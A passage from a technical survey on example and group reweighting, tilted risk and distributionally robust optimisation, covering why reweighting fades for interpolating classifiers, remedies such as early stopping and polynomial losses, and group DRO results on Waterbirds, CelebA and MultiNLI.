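This doesn't contradict the gains that Li and colleagues report when one class is rare. Holland attributes those gains to limited models and imperfect optimisation. It also matters whether the test data have the same class proportions as the training data, since a classifier that does better on the rare class may have a higher error rate overall. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large comparison in which reweighting in general did no better than ERM on most real datasets. The researchers who ran it attributed earlier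 reports of gains to poorly tuned ERM baselines.

### Adversaries who reweight groups

Theorem 1 fails when the adversary has to treat some examples alike. Suppose 90 per cent of patients attend a large hospital and 10 per cent a small one. Classifier A is wrong on 10 per cent of the patients at each. Classifier B is wrong on 5 per cent at the large hospital and 45 per cent at the small one, for an overall error rate of 9 per cent. B has the lower risk under ERM and under every finite tilt over single patients. Under a tilt over hospitals, A has the lower risk once t is above about 1.2, because a group's average loss can lie between 0 and 1.

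*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) makes the same distinction for CVaR. The CVaR of individual losses does not depend on whether the high losses are spread over many inputs or concentrated on one that the model systematically gets wrong. Taking CVaR over the average losses of subgroups gives a different criterion.

Hu and colleagues propose this kind of restriction as a remedy, using an f-divergence ball over the mix of groups. The user chooses the groups, for instance by class, subtype, or time and place of collection. A small chi-square ball then penalises the spread of the groups' error rates, just as it penalises the spread of individual losses in DRO over examples.

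They compared ERM, DRO over examples and DRO over groups, using linear models, the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to any number of classes) and a KL ball of radius 0.5. The groups were classes in eight datasets and subtypes of classes in four of the same datasets. The table shows six of the twelve comparisons, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. "Shifted" means the worst-case error rate over mixtures of the groups, with the same radius as in training. All figures are percentages on held-out data.

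| Dataset and groups | ERM | DRO, examples | DRO, groups | ERM, shifted | DRO, examples, shifted | DRO, groups, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, classes | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Letter, classes | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| MNIST, classes | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
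| Letter, subtypes | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| Satimage, subtypes | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |

DRO over examples had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM in all twelve comparisons. By Theorem 1, its worst-case error rate over reweighted examples, which it was meant to improve, can't have been lower than ERM's either. The optimisation did work, since DRO reduced the worst-case surrogate loss, but this did not lead to a lower error rate. Hu and colleagues suspect that outliers caused this, but they did not test it.

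DRO over groups had the lowest shifted error rate in eleven of the twelve comparisons and was within 0.1 points of ERM in the other. However, it often raised the ordinary error rate considerably. On the letter data with subtypes, it nearly doubled the ordinary error rate while lowering the shifted rate by 9 points. The comparison also favours DRO over groups, since the test used the same groups and radius as the training.

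Right-or-wrong rewards for language models have a similar structure. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular training methods maximise, averaged over prompts, some increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. Maximising any of these functions is the same problem when there is only one prompt. When there are several, each prompt acts like a group with its own error rate, and the best model can differ between methods unless a single model can answer every prompt correctly.

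### Random answers and altered inputs

Zhai and colleagues avoid the equivalence without using groups, by choosing a classifier at random for each prediction. If they choose among five classifiers that are each wrong on a different 10 per cent of the examples, half of the examples have an expected loss of 0.2 and the other half have 0. The average error rate is still 10 per cent, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 1 for a single classifier to 0.2. The tilted risk of these expected losses falls from 0.77 to 0.14 at t = 10, but rises from 0.011 to 0.057 at t = −10, so the single classifier is better under a negative tilt.

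To build such a mixture, Zhai and colleagues train a sequence of classifiers and weight each example by e raised to a constant times the number of earlier classifiers that got it wrong. These are tilted weights, with the count of past errors as the loss. On four datasets, the mixture had a much lower CVaR than ERM for small α and about the same for large α. It achieved this partly by making more errors on examples that ERM gets right. They also note that someone refused credit by a random classifier could keep applying until approved.

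An adversary who alters the inputs, for example by changing a few pixels in a photograph, also breaks the equivalence, because the worst-case error rate depends on how close the examples lie to the decision boundary. Two classifiers with the same ordinary error rate can therefore have very different worst-case error rates. Surrogate losses are also less reliable in this setting. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) explains that no convex loss guarantees the lowest worst-case error rate for every data distribution, even with an unrestricted model, although the known counterexample is unusual in that both classes have the same distribution.

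Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, require the surrogate to rank every pair of classifiers correctly under a Wasserstein adversary, which is a stronger condition than having a good minimiser. They prove that only the 0–1 loss meets this condition, up to a positive factor and a constant for each label. With cross-entropy, a classifier whose worst-case error rate is almost 1 can score better than one whose worst-case error rate is 0.

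The ranking problem arises even without an adversary. Suppose one classifier gets every example right by a tiny margin, so its average logistic loss is just under log 2, or 0.693. Another has a score of zero on 99 per cent of the examples, which Le and colleagues count as errors, and is right with great confidence on the remaining 1 per cent. Its average loss is 0.686, so it ranks higher by logistic loss despite its 99 per cent error rate. This does not contradict Hu and colleagues' Theorem 2, which covers only the best classifier that an unrestricted model can reach, not the ranking of the others.

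## Classifiers that can fit every training example

Large neural networks can often fit all of their training examples, which researchers call *interpolation*. If some θ gives zero loss on every example, no other θ can do better on any of them, so that θ minimises the average loss, the largest loss and the tilted risk at every t. For finite t, every minimiser of the tilted risk must then fit every example, because the tilted risk is zero only when every loss is zero. ERM and min-max training then have the same solutions. Only the min-min limit allows other solutions, because it requires a perfect fit on just one example.

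In practice, training may stop before the fit is perfect. There are also usually many interpolating solutions, so the training method determines which one the classifier learns.

### Rare cases and approximate solutions

With the 0–1 loss, a classifier whose largest loss is below 1 makes no mistakes. An average loss of 0.001 on a million examples allows a thousand mistakes, all of which may be on the same kind of example. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) shows how this happens with a distribution that has two kinds of input.

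We multiply each input by its label, so a linear classifier θ is right when its inner product with the result is positive. The common case is (α, 1), and the rare case, which has probability ε, is (α, −2α), where α is small. The vector (1, 0) classifies both correctly. Once the training set contains the rare case, any classifier with no training errors is also perfect on new data. With ε = 0.001, about 8,800 examples are enough for this with 95 per cent probability.

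Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates θ using a few random examples at a time, takes much longer to find such a classifier. Suppose α = 0.01, θ starts at zero and each step uses one example. The first example is almost certainly the common case, which adds 1 (times the step size) to the second coordinate. An update on the rare case subtracts only 0.02 from that coordinate and adds 0.01 to the first. θ needs at least 40 such updates to classify the rare case correctly, which takes about 40,000 steps because the rare case appears once in a thousand examples. In general, SGD needs at least on the order of 1/(αε) steps.

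Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler reduce this to roughly 1/α + 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, by playing out the game between trainer and adversary. The trainer is an ordinary learning algorithm that updates θ on one example at a time, and the adversary chooses the examples. Half the time it picks uniformly at random, and otherwise in proportion to a stored weight for each example. After each step, it multiplies the chosen example's weight by exp(ηℓ/p), where ℓ is the example's loss, p is the probability of choosing it, and η is a small constant. Dividing by p compensates for rarely chosen examples, so the logarithm of each weight tracks the example's total loss so far. These are tilted weights that use accumulated loss instead of current loss. A tree structure keeps the time needed to choose an example and update its weight proportional to log N.

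If the learner can make only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence of examples, a majority vote over classifiers sampled from the run will fit the whole training set with high probability. In the experiments, the last classifier did about as well as the vote.

Those experiments used 28,000 image crops with faces and 246,000 without. The game reached zero training error after about 30 epochs (passes through the data), while SGD still had an error of 0.13 per cent after 14,000. The test error was 0.14 per cent for the game and 0.35 per cent for SGD. At a training error of 0.13 per cent, a random batch of 64 contains a misclassified example only about one time in twelve, so most of SGD's steps have little to correct.

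However, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler had first removed every image that an SGD-trained network of the same design misclassified. This guaranteed that a perfect fit existed, but it also removed many of the mislabeled images that would have hurt the performance of a method focused on large losses.

A few rare examples can be enough to learn from, because the common examples rule out most classifiers and the rare ones are needed only to rule out the wrong ones that remain. Suppose the remaining classifiers define a face by different combinations of eyes, nose, mouth and skin colour, and every wrong combination fails on at least an eighth of rare cases. A few dozen rare examples would then be enough to rule out the wrong combinations, but only if training continues until the classifier fits those examples.

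### How ERM approaches the maximum margin

On linearly separable data, where some linear classifier gets every example right, ERM with a suitable loss turns into a min-max method by itself. Take the exponential loss, e^(−margin), and write θ as its length s times a direction u of length 1. If m_i(u) is the margin of example i for the direction u, then

$$\frac1s\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-s\,m_i(u)}\right)$$

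is the tilted risk of the values −m_i(u) at tilt s. For a fixed length, minimising the average exponential loss is therefore the same as minimising the tilted risk of the negative margins, with the norm of the parameters as the tilt. As s grows, the best direction approaches the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible, called the *maximum-margin* direction. By the bound for tilted solutions, its smallest margin is within (log N)/s of the best achievable.

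Nothing in ERM fixes s. Once a classifier gets every example right, making θ longer lowers every loss, so training keeps increasing the norm. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after k steps of gradient descent

$$\theta_k=\hat\theta\,\log k+\text{a remainder},$$

where θ̂ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, and it never grows faster than log log k. The result holds from any starting point, provided that the steps are small enough and the loss is smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail. The logistic loss qualifies, since it is close to e^(−margin) for large margins.

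As the norm s grows, the tilted weights concentrate on the examples with the smallest margins, so θ eventually moves along a combination of those examples alone.

This tilt increases very slowly. After k steps, the training loss falls as 1/k, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks only as 1/log k, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves the distance.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5 and the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. But the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because a longer θ also assigns higher probability to the remaining wrong predictions. Stopping when the validation loss began to rise would have missed some of the improvement in accuracy.

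Their theorem covers linear models and some special cases of deep networks. *Position* (2026) describes later work by Lyu and Li that extends the maximum-margin result to *homogeneous* networks. In these networks, multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li found that margins, adjusted for the norm, kept growing after the networks had fitted their training images.

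The optimiser also determines how to measure the length of θ. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) compares versions of Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each parameter. When Adam uses all the data at every step, it maximises the margin relative to the largest coordinate of θ rather than the ordinary length of θ. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam with one example per step ended closer to the ordinary maximum-margin direction.

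### Why tilts and weights lose their effect

If every loss is below d, any two tilted weights differ by at most a factor of e^(|t|d). With t = 10 and all losses below 0.001, the weights are within about 1 per cent of each other. Training with any fixed tilt therefore approaches ERM as the losses approach zero, though the tilt may have affected earlier training steps.

Fixed weights, such as a tenfold weight on a rare class, don't fade in this way. But they also stop mattering on separable data, because multiplying an exponential loss by w has the same effect as subtracting log w from the margin:

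$$w\,e^{-s\,m}=e^{-s\,\left(m-\frac{\log w}{s}\right)}.$$

A weight of 256 reduces the margin per unit length by 5.5/s, which tends to zero as the norm grows. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally analyze this loss of influence in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain it more simply for whole-number weights in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

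Weights do affect how long training takes. In the two-case example with exponential loss, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, gradient descent from zero with steps of size 1 needs about 1.9 million steps to classify the rare case correctly. With equal weights, it needs about 1,400. Both runs approach the same direction, (1, 0).

For linear regression with squared loss, the solution stays finite. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and both targets are 3. Every θ of the form (1 + c, 1 + c, 2 − c) fits both examples. Gradient descent from zero can only add multiples of the two inputs, however the examples are weighted, and the only perfect fit of this form is (1, 1, 2). It is also the shortest perfect fit, since the squared length of θ is 6 + 3c². Any fixed positive weights therefore lead to the same minimum-norm solution if the steps are small enough.

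*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to methods whose weights change during training, as they do in most forms of DRO. For linear regression with linearly independent inputs, any such method that drives the training loss to zero ends at the same θ as ERM started from the same point. The loss reaches zero if the steps are small enough and each example's weight converges to a positive constant. CVaR may not meet the condition on weights, because it can give examples zero weight.

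For very wide fully connected networks with squared loss, the eventual predictions of reweighted training and ERM differ by at most order (width)^(−1/4), with high probability. This theorem relies on the network behaving almost like a linear model throughout training, which networks used in practice may not do. With the logistic loss, the norm of the weights grows without limit and the linear approximation no longer holds, so Zhai and colleagues prove the unregularised result only for linear classifiers.

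### Experiments with deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relation to the weights. On a typical test image, 82 per cent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed, compared with 78 per cent of models that differed only in their random start. The comparison is slightly unfair because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some random variation.

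When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 per cent of the training labels, the weights still made little difference to the final networks. For a language model that judged whether two sentences mean the same thing, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, although people usually train that model for three or four. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments and also found an early effect that faded.

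Removing examples had a lasting effect, unlike weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the network assigned more images to the other class, and compensating weights did not correct this. The theory predicts such a difference, since deleting an example can move the maximum-margin boundary but reweighting an example cannot.

Results from Wang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the theory. They trained networks to distinguish blond from dark hair using 2 per cent of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The smallest of the four groups, defined by hair colour and sex, had only 33 training images. Without early stopping or strong regularisation, all the networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy. Accuracy on the worst group was 43.1 per cent with both ERM and fixed weights, but 60.4 per cent with group DRO. So fitting all the training data does not by itself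 make every reweighting method equivalent to ERM. A finite-width network may classify every training image correctly and still be far from the limit that the theorems describe.

### What restores a difference

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why re-weighting then helps, using a two-layer linear model trained by squared loss. Half the classes have R times as many examples as the other half. The model learns to tell the large classes apart first, then the large from the small, and finally the small from each other. The delay between the first and last steps, divided by the time of the first, is √R − 1. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, it is at most √2 − 1. At R = 100, re-weighting reduces the delay from 9 to 0.29, although the weighted and unweighted models end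 with the same fit.

They saw the same order in a network trained on handwritten digits, with 100 examples in each of two classes and 10 in each of two others. Under ordinary training, the network separated the large classes by step 40 but the small ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The speed also depended on which digits they used, but weighting helped the small classes in every configuration they tried.

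*Weight decay*, or an L2 penalty, keeps the norm from growing without limit, so the shift of (log w)/s never disappears. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of class weights, while dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not limit the norm, restored none. But with an L2 penalty, the effect of the class weights depends on the penalty's strength, and it isn't clear how to choose a strength that gives the desired effect.

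A weak penalty may not be enough to move predictions far from those of ERM. For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that if a regularised model's training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε. This bound is fairly loose, because √ε is still 0.1 when ε is 0.01. The same researchers tested a linear model on six images of digits, five zeros and a one. With a penalty of 0.1, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters. With a penalty of 10, the three methods reached different parameters, but none could still fit the training data. Strong penalties also matter for group DRO on the bird photographs in the next section.

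*STaR-DRO* (2026), a method for training language models to do well on every group, treats weight decay as part of what makes training robust and recommends values between 0.05 and 0.15. It also delays reweighting until at least the second epoch. This need not contradict the evidence that weights help most at the start, because Zhao and Thrampoulidis use weights known from the class sizes, whereas STaR-DRO has to use each group's losses to estimate which groups are hard, and these losses are unreliable early in training.

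Changing the tail of the loss also works. Wang and colleagues use a loss that falls as 1/margin^a for large margins. Doubling the norm then divides every loss by the same factor, 2^a, so it doesn't shift influence towards the worst examples. On separable data, the direction of θ approaches the one that minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{m_i(u)^a},$$

which depends on the weights. For two perpendicular inputs of equal length and a = 1, the ratio of the margins is the cube root of the ratio of the weights, so a weight of 8 doubles the margin.

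If one class has τ times as many examples as the other, the usual correction is to weight the smaller class by τ. Because of the cube root, Wang and colleagues recommend a weight of about τ³ instead. They show that this weight makes the test error tend to zero as the data grow in a model with two well-separated clusters in many dimensions. In the same model, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

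The table compares this loss with cross-entropy on the CelebA sample and on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs. It gives accuracy in per cent on balanced test sets, averaged over ten runs. The stronger weights are the usual ones raised to the power 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for CelebA.

| Training | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, polynomial | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial |
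|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a perfect fit, no weights | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| To a perfect fit, usual weights | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| To a perfect fit, stronger weights | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Stopped early, usual weights | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Stopped early, stronger weights | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

Among networks that fit every training example perfectly, weighting the examples helped with the polynomial loss but not with cross-entropy. On CelebA, however, ordinary cross-entropy with early stopping did better than every network trained to a perfect fit. Using the polynomial loss would not help a fixed tilt, because tilted weights become equal as the losses approach zero, whatever the loss function's tail.

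The training loss can also require different margins for different groups. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) multiply each example's margin in the logistic loss by a factor that depends on its class. Halving the factor for a rare class doubles the margin its examples need to reach the same loss. For linear classifiers on separable data, as the limit on the classifier's norm grows, the solution approaches one that gives the rare class twice the margin of the common class. Adding a constant to one class's scores has no such effect, since it amounts to a fixed weight. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the analysis of gradient descent to both kinds of adjustment.

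The multiplying factors can hurt at the start of training. When all scores are zero, an example's gradient is proportional to its factor, so the rare class gets half the influence just when it is furthest behind. Kini and colleagues therefore combine the factors with added constants, which help early in training.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on the cats and dogs, this combination reached 69.3 per cent, but only 58.6 per cent with settings from the range that Kini and colleagues had recommended. Added constants alone reached 66.9 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for plain cross-entropy. In theory the effect of the constants disappears, so this again suggests that the networks were not close to the theoretical limit.

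These remedies are unnecessary when a model cannot fit all the data, because weights then change the solution. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies such a case, refitting only the last layer of a trained network with more examples than parameters. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) shows that well-chosen weights can give tighter bounds on the error in selected regions of the data. It concerns the statistical error of weighted ERM, so it doesn't contradict the results about which solution long training reaches.

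### How negative tilts can stall

A negative tilt has the same perfect solutions as ERM, but gradient descent may not reach them. With the logistic loss, let p be the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label. At a negative tilt, the example's influence on the gradient is proportional to

$$p^{|t|}(1-p).$$

This slope is close to zero when p is near 1, as in ERM, but also when p is near 0. An example that the model gets badly wrong therefore hardly affects training. Soudry and colleagues exclude this behaviour from their theorem by assuming that the slope of the loss does not vanish for very negative margins.

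Suppose 99 examples, again multiplied by their labels, lie at (1, 0) and one lies at (−1, 1). The vector (1, 2) classifies all of them correctly. If θ starts at (10, 0), the 99 have a margin of 10 and the last has a margin of −10. Under ERM, the slope of the loss is about 1 for the misclassified example and 0.000045 for each of the others, so training soon corrects the mistake. At t = −1, all 100 examples have the same influence, 0.000045. The 99 together outweigh the last one, so θ moves in a direction that
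 lowers the last example's margin further. Gradient descent with steps of size 1 would need more than 10⁴⁰ steps to reverse direction.

This is not a local minimum, because moving in the direction (1, 2) from any point lowers every loss. The gradient is therefore never exactly zero on separable data, but here it is too small to be useful. Li and colleagues start at t = 0 and lower the tilt gradually. This avoids the problem if ERM has already fitted every example, but by then all the losses are small, so the negative tilt changes little.

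## Image classification with known groups

When no model fits every group perfectly, the training objective determines how the error is divided among the groups. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and is trained on two groups. The large group holds 90 per cent of the examples and has an average loss of θ² + c, where c is noise that no θ can remove. The small group holds the other 10 per cent and has an average loss of (θ − 1)². The large group's loss is lowest at θ = 0 and the small group's at θ = 1. With c = 0.5, the average-case, worst-case and best-case solutions are as follows.

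| Solution | θ | Loss, large group | Loss, small group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Min-max | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Min-min | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.35 |

Min-max training moves θ towards the small group until the two losses are equal. Min-min training fits only the small group, because that group's loss is the only one that can reach zero.

With c = 1.5, ERM still gives θ = 0.1, since adding a constant does not move the minimum of an average. But the large group now has the larger loss everywhere between 0 and 1, so min-max training minimizes only that group's loss, which gives θ = 0. The large group's loss falls from 1.51 to 1.50, while the small group's rises from 0.81 to 1. The effect of worst-case training reverses at c = 0.8, where both groups have a loss of 0.81 under ERM. Above that value, worst-case training moves θ away from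 the small group, while a negative tilt over the groups moves θ towards it. At c = 1.5, a tilt of −1 gives θ = 0.22.

### Subtracting the loss that no model can avoid

The usual remedy is to compare groups by their *excess loss*, the group's loss minus the lowest loss any θ achieves on that group alone. Here those lowest losses are c and 0, so the excess losses are θ² and (θ − 1)². Their maximum is smallest at θ = 0.5 for any c.

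Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, recommend subtracting each group's attainable loss from its actual loss when some groups' data come from, for example, bad cameras. Plain min-max training would slightly improve performance on such a group and make it far worse elsewhere. The subtraction produces one model that does almost as well on each group as a model trained for that group alone. They add that if even the dedicated models perform unacceptably, there is no point in using DRO until someone has improved the data or the model.

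Agarwal and Zhang (2022) study the same criterion, which they call minimax regret, in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. In one of their examples, a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, has to predict both a quantity that is always 0.1 and a fair coin flip worth 0 or 1. With squared loss, 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.04 on the constant quantity and 0.29 on the coin, and 0.6 has 0.25 and 0.26. Min-max training selects 0.6, which lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03, although most of the coin's loss is unavoidable and 0.6 is far worse on the constant quantity. The largest excess loss over the better candidate is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so minimax regret selects 0.3.

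Excess loss is sometimes a worse guide than loss itself. Agarwal and Zhang also describe a choice between a model with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups and a second model with losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. A third model has a loss of 0 on the first group but is useless for the second. Compared with that model, the other two have large excess losses on the first group, so minimax regret picks the model with the loss of 0.9 because its loss on the first group is slightly lower. Most people would prefer the second model, which min-max training picks.

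The attainable losses also have to be estimated. A network that can fit all its training data has an attainable training loss of zero on every group, so subtracting it changes nothing. Held-out data avoid this problem, but a small group may have too few held-out examples for a reliable estimate. Regret can also be computationally hard to minimise. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that, in its setting, the problem becomes NP-hard once the user puts general convex constraints on the future mix of groups.

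### Min-max training as ERM on a different mixture

In the two-group example, ERM on data with a share s from the small group gives θ = s. The min-max solution therefore matches ERM on a dataset with 25 per cent of its examples from the small group when c = 0.5, and ERM on a dataset without the small group when c = 1.5. The excess-loss solution matches ERM on a balanced dataset.

For all convex losses, a min-max solution also minimises some weighted average of the group losses. At a min-max solution, no small change in θ can lower the loss of every group that ties for worst, since that would lower the maximum. This is possible only if some weighted average of those groups' gradients is zero. Because the losses are convex, a point where the gradient of their weighted average is zero minimises that average. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues,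 2019) proves this for general convex sets of distributions. The result does not give the weights in advance, because they depend on the min-max solution.

When the loss is not convex, a point with zero gradient may not be a minimum. Sagawa and colleagues give a two-example case where the min-max solution has a largest loss of 0.6, while ERM has a largest loss of 1 under any weighting. But Słowik and Bottou show that every local minimum of ERM on a mixture is also a local minimum of the min-max problem after subtracting a suitable constant from each group's loss. They also argue that the algorithms people use to train networks can only find min-max solutions that ERM on some mixture could also find. If so, the practical question is whether min-max training finds better weights than a simple rule such as equal weights.

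### The Waterbirds and CelebA tasks

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land. The bird and the background together define four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95 per cent of the training images right and every image in the two small groups wrong.

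The CelebA task is the hair-colour task described earlier, with the full training set. Of its 162,770 portraits, 1,387 show blond men, and 2 per cent of the men are blond, compared with 24 per cent of the women. Sagawa and colleagues also used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs that a language model classifies as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions than in the other pairs. The smallest of the six MultiNLI groups contains 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

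*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any group. The average accuracies below weight each group by its share of the training data. For Waterbirds, the validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, which makes accuracy on rare groups easier to measure. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a real validation set would probably be as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning for worst-group accuracy noisier.

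### The group DRO algorithm

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, with the same probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the example's loss ℓ and multiply q_g by e^{ηℓ}, where η is a small constant.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Move θ a step against the gradient of ℓ, with a step size proportional to q_g.

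If the groups start with equal weights, each group's weight is proportional to exp(ηL), where L is the total loss on the examples drawn from that group so far. These are tilted weights based on accumulated losses, like those in the face-recognition game of Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler. A lasting gap in loss between two groups therefore has a growing effect on their weights. With η = 0.1 and a constant gap of 0.1, the worse group has e times the weight of the other after 100 draws from each, and about 22,000 times after 1,000. Because this ratio keeps growing, the algorithm approaches the min-max solution without an infinite tilt.

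Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of the algorithm, which gave priority to the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable. For convex losses, averaging θ over the T steps of their own algorithm gives a worst-group loss within order m/√T of the lowest possible, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of groups. In practice they use small batches, and a run takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training.

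They also offer a correction for small groups, which networks can more easily fit without learning anything that generalizes. It adds C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples. With C = 2, the best value for Waterbirds, it adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The correction works in the opposite direction to the excess-loss remedy. It gives small groups more weight because their loss on new data will probably be higher than their training loss.

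### Results with and without strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues started from networks already trained on large general datasets. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, without the correction for small groups. "Standard" means training to convergence with the usual small L2 penalty, or with none for MultiNLI. The strong penalties are 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Early stopping means training for one epoch on images and three on text.

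| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
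| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, both methods fit at least 99 per cent of every training group, so the objectives hardly differ, as interpolation theory predicts. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement in this setting. The results on CelebA and MultiNLI support this, but on Waterbirds group DRO gained 17 points.

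When strong regularisation prevents a perfect fit, the choice of objective matters a great deal. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified 35.7 per cent of the worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5 per cent for group DRO. But gaps of 60 or 80 points exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because the settings that help it make ERM much worse.

Sagawa and colleagues made a fairer comparison by separately tuning ERM, group DRO and *equal sampling*, which draws equally often from every group and otherwise trains as usual. They chose each method's penalty and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The next table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

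| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling alone gives about seven eighths of group DRO's gain over ERM. Some of the remaining eighth may come from the correction for small groups, which only group DRO used. In the earlier experiment with a strong penalty, that correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent on CelebA. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does worse than ERM, so the whole gain there comes from the adaptive weights.

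### Balancing the groups

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tuned the simple methods more thoroughly. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each combination five times, and again chose the settings by worst-group validation accuracy. Besides equal sampling, they tested *subsampling*, which discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. In their fourth dataset, CivilComments, a language model has to label online comments as toxic or not, and the groups are based on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion.

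| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

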